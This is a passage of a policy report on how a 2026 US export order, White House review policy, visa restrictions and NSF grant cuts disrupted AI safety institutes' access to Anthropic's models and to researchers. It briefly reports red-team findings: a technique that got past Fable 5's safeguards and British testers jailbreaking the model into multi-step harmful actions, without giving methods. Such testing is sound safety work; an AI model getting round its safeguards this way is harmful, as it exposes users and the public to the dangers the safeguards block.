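### Who kept access and how it returned

The order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Some of the roughly 200 organisations that already had the older Mythos Preview, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, could therefore keep using it (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*).

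Constantin also described ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as cut off, but the agency had lost only an offer of access. Earlier that month, an ENISA official had confirmed that it did not yet have active access (Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*).

After 26 June, access depended more on a person's employer than on their nationality. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted the foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A British engineer at one of the listed American organisations could use Mythos 5 again, but the exemption did not cover the British government's testers in London. This is a problem for plans to relocate safety researchers, because someone who left a government post for a listed American company would have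 regained access before someone who moved to an institute abroad.

The controls ended after Anthropic changed its safeguards and made several promises. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, and found that it stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The American centre tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic also agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a letter from Lutnick that Reuters saw and DW described.

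In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the American government expanded early access to its most capable models, technical staff to help with the tests, and significant computing power. The shock therefore gave American testers more resources. Anthropic made no similar promises to foreign institutes. The Commerce Department could send another letter as quickly as it had sent the first.

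No safety institute outside the United States could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 during the shutdown, not even those with secure budgets and independent governments, because they all relied on the same permission.

The damage this did is harder to judge because the institutes haven't published a list of the tests they postponed. The British institute had already tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so it may have lost little in 18 days. By 25 July it was running Mythos 5 in its own cybersecurity tests (iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*).

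### ENISA's wait for Mythos

ENISA waited much longer for access than the order lasted. Anthropic met the European Commission in San Francisco on 29 May and then offered ENISA access to Mythos. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides were still discussing in early June how ENISA would keep the model secure. On 10 September, 104 days after the meeting, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*).

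The export order was in force for only 18 of those days. American restrictions probably explain some of the remaining delay, since Anthropic was still seeking the government's agreement to give Mythos 5 to foreign partners after the order ended. Europe also wasn't ready to receive the model. The Commission and ENISA are planning a secure testing platform, which they expect to finish by the end of 2026, according to Techzine. If the platform had already existed, ENISA might have started testing before 12 June, but the order would then have interrupted the tests.

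The threat of legal compulsion may have helped ENISA get access to Mythos. In spring, the Commission's spokesman had said the Commission would make sure it got access to the model, if needed, once the AI Office's powers took effect in August (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). ENISA got access 39 days after those powers took effect. But OpenAI had already given ENISA its GPT-5.6-Cyber model, which suggests that a company can have its own reasons to cooperate. Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that Anthropic's decision followed discussions with the Commission, but did not mention a legal demand.

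Anthropic had launched a newer model than Mythos 5, called Mythos 5.1, nine days earlier, but ENISA did not receive it.

### Mythos 5.1 and the September hold

The second interruption began less visibly. On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)), without first giving Mythos 5.1 to the British institute. The Financial Times reported this about a week later, and The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that comparable American organisations received the model.

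| Date | Event | Who decided, as far as is known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 launches without British testing | Anthropic, possibly at the government's request |
| Early September | The British institute tests GPT-6 Astra before its public release | OpenAI |
| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House wants American reviews first | Office of the National Cyber Director |
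| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed its request | The Trump administration |
| 12 October | Narayan confirms that Britain will keep early access | Both governments, by his account |

Anthropic has never publicly explained its decision, but there are several signs that the government was involved. In August, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of partners who could use their most advanced models. The White House called participation voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it wrote that it was coordinating with the American government to extend access to foreign partners.

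A senior official later told Politico that American policy had been to review each new frontier model first (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). In June, the same White House office had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

Britain's access to GPT-6 Astra complicates this account. In a statement about Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office said that the British institute had tested Astra only the week before (ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Anthropic may have been more cautious than OpenAI because it had faced an export order less than three months earlier. Or American reviewers may have already finished with Astra, in which case sharing it with Britain would have been consistent with the policy. The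 public evidence can't settle which explanation is right, but Anthropic probably considered what the American government wanted when it made its choice.

It is also unclear how many models Anthropic withheld. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two refusals within a month. Politico named only one model, Mythos 5.1, so the two may have been a single refusal reported twice.

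The hold lasted 17 days, measured from Politico's report to the Telegraph's. The White House must have made its request before Politico's report, but has not published the date. The British institute waited 40 days for Mythos 5.1, measured from the launch to the reported reversal.

The British institute was without Anthropic's newest Mythos model for at least 58 of the 124 days between the release of Mythos 5 on 9 June and the reversal on 11 October. Export controls accounted for 18 of those days, and the wait for Mythos 5.1 accounted for the other 40. If the institute did not get Mythos 5 until 25 July, the total rises to 86 days. It therefore lacked the model for roughly half to two thirds of the period. The earlier worked example assumed that permission would be available 90% of the time. That looks optimistic for models of this kind, although the 2026 figure is not a forecast, since it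 covers only one developer's most restricted model during an unusually bad few months.

### What institutes in Asia and Canada had to lose

There is no public sign that the Japanese, South Korean, Singaporean or Canadian institutes received Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1. In June, Anthropic extended access to Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries*. Some of those organisations may be in these four countries, but access for a bank or a power company doesn't let a safety institute test the model.

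These institutes probably lost little in June and September because they had little access to begin with, so the interruptions can't show how well they would cope with losing it. The interruptions also show how hard it might be to call on these institutes in an emergency. Britain was asking for the return of an arrangement that had worked for years, while an institute without one would have to negotiate from the beginning, as ENISA did.

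### Testing without permission

A foreign institute can always test models that the public can use. Anthropic's public and restricted models have the same underlying abilities, so the public version is a good substitute on many subjects. Anthropic reports that its latest pair, the public Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2, scored 74.6% and 75.3% on a test of scientific research. But for tests of hacking, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives results only for Mythos, because Fable's safeguards intervene.

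Fable 5 passed the requests it blocked to an older model, Opus 4.8. Testers could therefore learn how well the safeguards worked, but not what an attacker could do after getting past them. This makes the public version least informative about hacking and biology, two of the subjects that safety institutes most need to study. Testing it also comes too late to influence the release, and the June order showed that access to even a public model can end suddenly.

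Open-weight models are a more reliable fallback. Once an institute has downloaded one, neither the developer nor a foreign government can switch it off. With enough computing power, the institute can also study the weights directly and retrain the model to see what it does without its safeguards.

TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reported in August that the American review process covers only closed models. Export rules also contain an exception for widely distributed software. This exception might protect weights that are already public, but no court appears to have ruled on the question.

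The June dispute gives some evidence that this fallback could be useful. Anthropic repeated the tasks in Amazon's report with Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and it found the same flaws as Fable 5. It could also reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. An institute could therefore have studied that particular danger without American permission.

Anthropic had an interest in showing that its model posed no special risk, and the tasks were easy enough that several of its older models could do them too. Success on them is weak evidence of ability to do harder work, such as the British institute's 32-step simulated attack, which Mythos Preview completed in three of ten attempts. Testing Kimi also cannot reveal a weakness in Fable's safeguards. An institute that worked only on open-weight models could keep its skills and methods up to date, but it could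 not tell a minister whether a new American model was safe to release.

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so relying on them would replace some dependence on Washington with dependence on Beijing. The risk is smaller in one respect, because a Chinese ban on publishing weights would stop new downloads, but institutes would keep their existing copies. Those copies would become less useful, though, as closed models improved.

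Governments could legally require companies to give safety institutes access to closed models. After the news about Mythos 5.1, Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute "has no teeth" if it relies on companies volunteering their models, and that governments should make testing mandatory. This would help if a company preferred not to cooperate, but not if an American order conflicted with the requirement.

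### The American case for going first

The White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the new models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The case for this order is strongest for models that are good at hacking. Mythos Preview found thousands of software vulnerabilities, and whoever learns of such a flaw first can repair it or exploit it. If American agencies test first, they can repair flaws while few people have the model. Each additional tester could also leak a dangerous finding.

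The official who spoke to Politico gave a second reason for American review, which was that "they're American companies". The United States has legal authority over these developers, and American voters would probably blame their own government if a release went badly. Keegan McBride, of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. From that viewpoint, a British-led network of testers could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

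But the United States can review models first without excluding other countries. If American reviewers finished early enough, the British institute could still test a model before release, as may have happened with GPT-6 Astra. The policy does the most harm when a company releases a model before foreign testers have tested it. That happened with Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic limited the harm by releasing the model only to vetted partners.

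Excluding an ally also reduces the amount of testing. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that the British institute has more capacity than its American counterpart. The National Security Agency's secret work may narrow that gap for hacking, but a second team can still find problems that the first one missed. Xander Davies wrote that his British team got past Fable 5's safeguards on single questions within a few hours, and that after two more days the team could sometimes get the model to take several harmful steps in a row.

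Another objection is that allied testers may not be the biggest security risk. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's former chief scientist, said AI companies lacked the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Keeping the British institute out would not make such theft harder.

### How much influence allies have

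Britain regained access although it had no legal power to demand it. The Telegraph credited lobbying by Narayan, and Narayan said the two governments had worked closely. That supports the view that allies can influence American decisions, at least when they have something to offer. The British institute finds faults that companies want to fix, and American developers want to keep their foreign customers. After the June order, French politicians Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau urged Europeans to support domestic companies such as Mistral. More interruptions would make that argument more persuasive.

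Still, the evidence for British influence comes mostly from the British side. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about the reversal, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House may have reversed course for other reasons. On 9 October, two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents, which suggests the administration was already becoming more interested in safety. American agencies may also have finished the reviews they wanted.

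Allied pressure had less visible effect in June. The European Commission objected that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners, and the British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. The Commerce Department nevertheless restored access to Mythos 5 for American organisations first. The changes that ended the controls addressed American concerns about Fable 5's safeguards.

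Narayan was cautious about how long the new arrangement would last. He was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). McBride went further and called any British AI strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious".

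Smaller countries would find it harder to repeat Britain's success. Britain has the best-funded institute and a close intelligence relationship with the United States, while Kenya or Singapore would have less to offer in return for access. The International Network could try to negotiate for all its members, but the United States is a member and could refuse to support a joint request.

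## What migration records and surveys show about visas and safety researchers

Researchers who lose a post in one country can strengthen a safety institute in another only if they get a job and a visa there. Since 2025, the United States has made it harder for foreign researchers to enter and stay. These restrictions are themselves a political shock, but they might help other countries if people who would have gone to America went to London, Montreal or Tokyo instead.

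### American restrictions and their legal status

| Measure | Start | Status in late 2026 | People most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in student visa interviews | May 2025 | Ended after about three weeks; social media checks followed | New students and exchange visitors |
| Travel bans | June 2025 | Widened to 39 countries in January 2026 | Citizens of those countries |
| $100,000 fee for H-1B visas | September 2025 | Not collected; government appeal pending | Workers hired from abroad |
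| Weighted H-1B lottery | February 2026 | In force | Junior company staff |
| Four-year limit on student stays | Due in September 2026 | Struck down in November; appeal possible | PhD students |
| $70,000 fee for post-study work | Proposed in 2026 | Not final | New graduates |

The H-1B is the main American visa for skilled workers. In September 2025, Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B worker they brought in from abroad, on top of the usual $2,000 to $5,000. A judge rejected the US Chamber of Commerce's challenge to the fee that December (Mekelburg, *Trump’s $100,000 H-1B visa application fee upheld by judge*, 2025). But on 8 June 2026, another judge ruled for 20 states that the fee was an unlawful tax (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026).

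The government appealed the June ruling against the fee, but a higher court refused to restore the fee during the appeal, according to *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (Raymond, 2026). *Understanding the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026), a guide from the immigration services company Envoy Global, says that officials are not collecting the fee but that Trump has extended his order to September 2027. The ruling came 260 days after the fee took effect, too late for employers who had decided in March whether to enter that year's visa lottery.

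According to *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order* (Pavithran, 2026), the administration has also proposed a permanent fee of $103,265, which would apply only to new visas that count towards the annual cap. Universities and many non-profit research organisations are outside the cap, so the proposal would exempt them, unlike the 2025 order.

Employers subject to the H-1B cap must enter a lottery, which used to give every applicant the same chance. Since February 2026, each applicant has received between one and four entries, depending on how the salary compares with others for the same job in the same area (National Law Review). If each entry had a 20% chance of success, an applicant at the lowest wage level would have a 20% chance of a visa, and one at the highest level would have about a 59% chance.

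The rules for students have changed just as often. In spring 2025, the government ended the legal status of thousands of foreign students, and it has detained and deported many, according to *Fewer students are traveling from abroad to study at US universities* (Hollingsworth, 2026). A rule published in July 2026 would have admitted students and exchange visitors for at most four years at a time and made it harder for them to change courses or universities. A judge blocked the rule the day before it was due to take effect and struck it down on 16 November, according to NAFSA (2026), an association of international educators that was one of the plaintiffs.

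Optional Practical Training (OPT) allows foreign students to work in the United States after finishing a degree, for up to three years if they are scientists or engineers. In January 2026, the homeland security secretary wrote to a senator that the department was reconsidering the scheme (The PIE News, 2026). The department later proposed charging universities $70,000 for each participant.

### Where the restrictions affect a safety career

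A foreign safety researcher might earn a PhD in California on a student visa (F-1), work at a company for three years on Optional Practical Training (OPT), and then switch to an H-1B. The $100,000 H-1B fee never applied to that switch if the researcher stayed in the country and officials approved the change. It did apply when an employer hired the same researcher directly from London or Toronto. The fee therefore did little to drive out foreign researchers already in the United States, but it made the country a less useful refuge for people who lost posts elsewhere.

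Most visiting scholars and many postdoctoral researchers use the J-1 exchange visa. CUPA-HR (2026), an association of university personnel staff, says the July rule covered both F and J visas. The four-year limit would have been especially awkward for PhD students, since an American doctorate often takes five or six years. The limits on changing courses could have stopped a physics student from moving into AI safety halfway through.

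Established researchers can instead apply for the O-1 visa, which is for people with extraordinary ability. It has no lottery, and Trump's fee order did not cover it. A scientist with many well-known papers may qualify, but a promising 25-year-old who has just finished a training fellowship probably won't. The H-1B lottery is also hardest on people at that stage.

Both the fee and the lottery favour rich companies. A leading AI developer could pay $100,000 for a researcher it badly wanted, but that is more than most postdoctoral researchers earn in a year, and a small testing organisation would have to give up much of another salary to pay it. If the fee returns in its original form, foreign researchers who still reach the United States will be more likely to work for the companies whose models need independent testing.

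The travel bans cut off some people almost completely. NAFSA's guide to the December 2025 order, which compares the two bans, lists Iran among the 12 countries whose citizens the first ban barred from entry. The second ban stopped visitor, student and exchange visas for 19 other countries, including Nigeria and Senegal, according to Columbia ISSO's *Presidential Proclamation Expands List of Countries Subject to Travel Bans*. Unless an exception applied, a Nigerian researcher could not get a new visa to study at Berkeley or attend a conference in San Diego, although the order did not suspend H-1B visas. No member of the International Network is on the list, and neither is China or India, so the bans affect a small share of today's AI researchers, but they matter more to plans for building safety research in Africa.

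Short fellowships depend less on work visas. MATS, the training programme for safety researchers, has run groups in Berkeley and London, so it could in principle offer a place in Britain to someone who can't enter the United States. There seem to be no public figures on how many of its fellows have been kept out by American visa rules, or on where they went.

### Students who did not arrive

The best recent data on foreign students come from the Institute of International Education, which surveys American colleges each autumn. Its *Fall 2025 Snapshot on International Student Enrollment* (2025) covers the first year of restrictions, and Hollingsworth and UPI's *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%* (2026) reports the survey figures for the second.

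| Change from the previous autumn | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New international students | −17% | −15% |
| All international students | −1% | −9% |
| Graduates working under OPT | +14% | −6% |
| Institutions that answered | 828 | 809 |

If the two groups of colleges are comparable, the United States received about 29% fewer new international students in 2026 than in 2024. The 2025 survey had a large sample, covering colleges that taught 63% of the country's international students, according to IIE's *Four Things To Know About the Fall 2025 Snapshot* (2025). But the headline figures cover every subject and don't separately count AI students or those interested in AI safety.

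International graduate students matter most to research, and their number fell by 12% in 2025 while international undergraduates rose by 2%. The number of people on OPT was still growing that year because they had arrived before the restrictions. A fall in new students takes about two years to affect the hiring of master's graduates and five or more to affect the hiring of PhDs. American safety teams may therefore have seen little effect so far, and any gain for other countries could take just as long to appear.

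Colleges mostly blamed visas for the decline. In the 2026 survey, 88% named the application process as a reason and 70% named travel restrictions. These are administrators' opinions, and the students who stayed away might put more weight on cost or on not feeling welcome.

### AI researchers and the 89% fall

Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, including an 80% drop in the last year. If 100 people moved in 2017, then 55 moved in the year before the latest one and 11 in the latest. The number had therefore fallen by almost half before the latest drop, and the visa rules of 2025 can't explain that earlier decline.

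An 80% fall in one year is also large compared with the fall in student numbers. Visa rules may affect researchers more than students, or the count may be incomplete. Databases that trace careers through online profiles and publications tend to miss the newest moves, because people update their profiles late and papers take months to appear. More complete records could therefore show a smaller fall.

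Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* describes the people in this count as "AI researchers and developers", a much wider group than AI scientists. Fortune (2026) adds that more AI researchers still enter the United States than leave it. The net gain has slowed, but other countries still have few departing Americans to recruit.

### Scientists who say they might leave

In March 2025, the journal Nature asked its readers in the United States whether they were considering leaving because of Trump's changes to science. About three quarters of the roughly 1,600 respondents said yes, and many said they would go to Europe or Canada. The respondents chose to take part, so worried scientists were probably overrepresented, and people who consider leaving may not leave.

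Job applications are better evidence than survey answers because they take some effort. American scientists sent about a third more applications for jobs abroad through Nature's jobs site in the first three months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024. But one person can send several applications and never move, so the increase doesn't show how many scientists left.

Predictions about other people's intentions are even weaker evidence. In the 2026 college survey, 95% of institutions thought foreign students would probably look to another country if the government limited OPT. The government has not yet done so, and a student who looks elsewhere may still choose America. Earlier upheavals suggest that far fewer people may move than intend to. Most Soviet mathematicians stayed even after their country collapsed, and American researchers face nothing comparable.

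None of these surveys reports results for safety researchers separately. Safety researchers can often find other work nearby, so they have less reason to leave than, say, a climate scientist who has lost a federal grant.

### Money to attract researchers

NAFSA warned that China, Canada, Germany and Japan were "actively courting" students and researchers in 2025 while the United States turned them away, according to Higher Ed Dive.

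| Programme | Announced | Money offered | People sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose Europe for Science (EU) | May 2025 | €500 million over three years | No single target |
| Global Talent Fund (Britain) | June 2025 | £54 million (about $72 million) over five years | 60 to 80 researchers |
| Support for foreign researchers (Japan) | June 2025 | ¥100 billion (about $670 million) | No single target |
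| Research talent initiative (Canada) | December 2025 | C$1.7 billion (about $1.3 billion) over more than a decade | More than 1,000 researchers |

These amounts are budgets, so they are weak evidence of how many people have moved. They also cover different things. Britain's fund is roughly £700,000 to £900,000 per researcher, including laboratory and relocation costs. Canada's is about C$1.7 million per researcher, some of which pays for buildings and equipment. An AI safety researcher doesn't need a chemistry laboratory, but could spend the same amount on computing power.

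In March 2025, Aix-Marseille University in France offered €15 million for scientists who felt threatened in the United States. Nearly 300 people applied for about 20 planned posts, so a lack of jobs limited the programme more than a lack of interest did. By late June, the university had welcomed the first eight scientists.

None of the four national and European programmes is reserved for AI safety. Universities that receive the money can spend it on cancer research or batteries, and most of them probably will. The British institute's vacancies were likely more useful to an evaluator than all of these funds, because the institute already had secure computers and access to companies' models.

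### Conferences with a second site

Conference organisers have responded to visa problems faster than universities, because an event is easier to move than a career. NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, held its 2025 meeting in San Diego and added an official second site in Mexico City. The organisers cited rapidly growing attendance and the difficulty some participants had in getting visas. Researchers in Europe also organised EurIPS, a meeting in Copenhagen endorsed by NeurIPS, where people could present papers that the main conference had accepted.

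Visas were only part of the reason NeurIPS added a second site. The conference drew about 26,400 people in 2025, including online participants, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index report* (2026), and might soon have outgrown a single site anyway. But the second site let some researchers keep in touch with their field without entering the United States. It also cost little, because the conference already had its papers, reviewers and dates and needed only extra rooms.

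Researchers can also be refused visas for conferences outside the United States. In 2018, Canadian officials refused visas to many African researchers who had planned to attend a workshop for Black scientists at NeurIPS in Montreal, and similar refusals followed in Vancouver the next year. Partly for this reason, the organisers of ICLR, another large conference, chose Addis Ababa for 2020, although the pandemic forced the meeting online. Holding a conference at sites on several continents helps more people than only moving it out of the United States.

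### Entering Britain and the European Union

Britain's Global Talent visa suits a displaced researcher well because it doesn't require a job offer. Applicants must have won a prize or been endorsed by a body such as the Royal Society. At 2025 rates, the visa cost £766, and the compulsory health charge was £1,035 a year, payable in advance. A single researcher would pay £5,941 (about $7,900) for five years. The health charge is somewhat lower for children, so a couple with two children would pay about £21,200 (about $28,000).

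An employer can refund these costs, and they are small compared with salaries at an AI company, but they are a greater obstacle for a junior researcher who has just lost a job. The usual alternative, a Skilled Worker visa, requires an approved employer and generally a salary of at least £41,700, which some junior university posts don't pay.

In most EU countries, a researcher can get a residence permit by signing a hosting agreement with an approved research organisation. EU law lets researchers stay at least nine months after their project ends to look for other work. This makes universities and research institutes easier for foreigners to join than the AI Office, which has a citizenship rule. An American evaluator could still work for a French laboratory that advises the office.

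Low pay deters more researchers from joining the British institute than visa paperwork does. Leading American companies can offer several times the institute's top salary, including shares. They also have the newest models and the most computing power, which attract researchers who care little about money. Stricter American visa rules reduce this attraction only for people who can't get a visa, and the weighted lottery improves the odds for the senior staff these companies most want.

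The first results of that lottery fit this pattern. Employers entered 211,600 applications, 38.5% fewer than a year earlier (SHRM's *USCIS Reaches FY2027 H-1B Visa Cap*). Law firm WR Immigration's *H-1B Cap Reached* reports that 71.5% of the people selected held American advanced degrees, up from 57%, and only 17.7% of selected applications were at the lowest wage level. The $100,000 fee was also in force when employers applied, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the new odds. Together, the fee and the new odds favoured people who had already studied in America over those who might have come directly from Europe or Asia.

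### People who stay at home

Visa restrictions could build safety capacity abroad even if nobody moves. A student from Bangalore who can't go to Stanford might take a doctorate in India, teach others there and later join the country's new safety institute. Over a decade, many students like this could do more for a second centre of safety research than a few expensive recruits from California.

The early data give this idea little support. India had the largest net loss of AI talent of any country in the AI Index in 2025, with a score of −16.9, according to ThePrint. ThePrint also reports net losses for Canada (−7.1) and Germany (−2.4), two of the countries trying hardest to recruit scientists. People were still leaving India while far fewer AI researchers were moving to the United States, so many must have gone somewhere else. The Index describes India as changing from an exporter of talent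 to an importer, which may turn out to be right but does not match the 2025 figure.

Research outside the United States was already becoming more prominent before the new visa rules. According to Stanford HAI, the number of each year's 100 most-cited AI papers with an American author fell from 64 in 2021 to 46 in 2024, while the number with an Australian author rose from 6 to 14. Better universities and more investment abroad may have kept researchers in their home countries as much as American policy did.

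Companies can also move the work to where researchers live. Pavithran reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, and other large users of H-1B visas have taken steps to expand in India. The economist Britta Glennon found that American multinationals responded to earlier visa limits in the same way, by hiring more people in their foreign offices, especially in Canada, India and China. Researchers in these offices can stay near home, but they still work for an American company. The export order of June 2026 also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, so a safety team in an American company's Indian office could lose access to a model as quickly as the British institute did.

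## What grant records show about funding cuts and funder failures

Companies and governments employ many of the people who work on AI safety, but universities, charities and independent researchers depend largely on grants. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is a major public source for American universities, and a few rich donors provide much of the private money. Since January 2025, the Trump administration has cancelled more than a thousand NSF grants and slowed the award of new ones. In November 2022, a private donor that had promised about $160 million collapsed in about ten days.

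### What Congress provided and what NSF spent

For the 2026 financial year, which began in October 2025, Trump asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by 57%. Congress cut it by 3.4%, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of American biology societies. The House passed the bill by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15. For 2027, Trump asked for almost the same cut.

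| | NSF | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted for 2025 | $9.06 billion | About $1.5 billion |
| Requested for 2026 | $3.9 billion | Just over half the enacted sum |
| Enacted for 2026 | $8.75 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Requested for 2027 | $3.96 billion | $854 million |
| House committee's bill for 2027 | $7 billion | About $1 billion |
| Senate committee's bill for 2027 | $8.83 billion | $1.1 billion |

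The earlier NSF figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. The 2027 figures come from *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group that opposes the cuts.

The 2026 budget of NIST, the parent agency of the American AI centre, is a misleading baseline for the 2027 proposals, which all look like large cuts beside it. The $1.8 billion for 2026, reported in HFES's *FY 2026 Appropriations and Federal Policy Outlook*, probably includes earmarks, which are sums that Congress sets aside for particular local projects. AIP's *FY2027 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2026), a budget tracker from the American Institute of Physics, notes that NIST's budget has contained many earmarks in recent years. It describes the House figure as a cut of $160 million, which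 would put NIST's 2026 budget without earmarks at about $1.16 billion.

The 2027 budget is still unsettled. The Senate committee published its bills only on 12 November, and temporary funding runs out on 11 December (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*).

Congress protected NSF's total budget but had less control over how the agency used the money. *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reports that NSF had awarded 6,200 grants by mid-September 2026, compared with 8,600 at the same point a year earlier and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that. *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (Political Wire, 2026) relays a New York Times report that NSF had withheld $1.4 billion over the past year, about a fifth of its main research budget.

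Some of that money may still reach researchers. In August, *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026) summarised a Nature report that NSF had moved $1 billion into a central account, mostly for a programme on major challenges in fields such as advanced materials and AI. NSF had also begun to set aside the full cost of each grant upfront instead of paying it year by year.

The change in payment lowers the number of new grants even if total spending stays the same, but part of that effect is temporary. Suppose an agency spends $3 million a year on three-year grants of $300,000 each, and starts ten every year. If it switched to paying each grant in full at the start, it would still owe $3 million, a full year's budget, on grants already running. Once it had paid that, it could start ten a year again.

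A shift in funding between departments may last longer. NSF's research account was the same size in 2026 as in 2024, but Widder (2026) calculates in *TIP Was Sold as an Addition* that its six traditional research directorates, which include computing, lost a total of $860 million, or 16%. Congress had said that no directorate should fall more than 5% below its 2024 level, but all six did. Only the directorate for technology and partnerships gained, and much of its money goes to small businesses.

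### Cancelled grants and court orders

On 21 May 2025, NSF's list showed 1,752 cancelled grants worth $1.4 billion, according to *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants* by COSSA, an association of social science organisations. On 29 August, Grant Witness, a volunteer project that tracks cancellations, listed 1,552 cancelled grants with about $860 million still unpaid, and another 417 that NSF might have reinstated (Physics Today's *A crowdsourced database tracks US science grant cancellations*). The dollar amounts differ mostly because many grantees had already received part of their money.

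*NSF grant data update* (Scott, 2026) reports that, by June 2026, grants that were still cancelled had an unpaid value of $762 million. Grant Witness had just changed how it calculates these values, so the fall from the earlier figure of $860 million doesn't measure how much money NSF restored.

Nearly half of the grants on the May 2025 list were for science education, and another 18% were for the social sciences. NSF's *Updates on Priorities* (2025) lists diversity, environmental justice and misinformation among the subjects of the cancelled awards, and says grantees cannot appeal to the agency.

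Some researchers went to court instead. On 23 June 2025, a federal judge in San Francisco ordered three agencies to restore grants to University of California researchers, and NSF reinstated 114 within a week. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit appeals court kept only part of that order. In *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), it held that cancelling grants because they seemed to favour diversity probably violated free speech. But it found that researchers who objected only to receiving a form letter that gave no reasons were in effect bringing a contract claim, which the lower court probably had no power to hear.

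A researcher has a constitutional argument if the government cancelled the grant for its apparent viewpoint, but a much weaker case if the grant "no longer effectuates" the agency's priorities. An administration that lost interest in AI risk could use the second reason to cancel AI safety grants. The order covered only the University of California, so a researcher in Michigan with an identical letter would have needed another lawsuit.

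Other cuts affected whole universities. In May 2025, the administration cancelled all of Harvard's funding from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, according to Physics Today. That summer, NSF and two other agencies suspended grants worth hundreds of millions of dollars at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), alleging antisemitism and discrimination against women athletes. The judge ruled on 12 August that NSF's suspension broke the earlier order, and NSF restored the grants immediately, according to Science (2025).

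Choosing an uncontroversial subject doesn't protect an AI group from a campus-wide funding freeze. *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026) reports that in April 2026 NSF suspended 18 grants at Berkeley, one of the main centres of AI safety research, claiming that researchers had not fully disclosed foreign funding. It is unclear whether any of the 18 concerned AI safety. But the accusation could make American universities wary of accepting foreign money, which a safety group would need if federal funding stopped.

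### How little AI safety depended on NSF

NSF's main programme for AI safety was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which paid for basic research on guaranteeing that machine-learning systems behave safely. NSF announced $10.9 million in awards under the programme, about 0.1% of its budget for one year.

Even this programme relied partly on private money. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $5 million for it. If all of that went into the announced awards, private donors provided nearly half of the total.

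The programme also stopped taking proposals before the political shock. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call the agency has since archived, lists the last deadline as 16 January 2024. Trump returned to office a year later, so his administration did not close the programme, though it might have prevented a revival.

By a rough estimate, the programme's annual funding equalled about 2% of the field's spending. This assumes that the 1,100 or so full-time staff in AI safety organisations cost $150,000 each, or about $165 million a year, and that grantees spent the programme's $10.9 million over three years, or about $3.6 million a year.

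This narrow view leaves out a lot of academic work. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which defines safety more broadly, counted 11,829 US articles in six years. Many of the researchers who wrote them probably had federal grants for general work on machine learning or security, but nobody has published a count of how many did.

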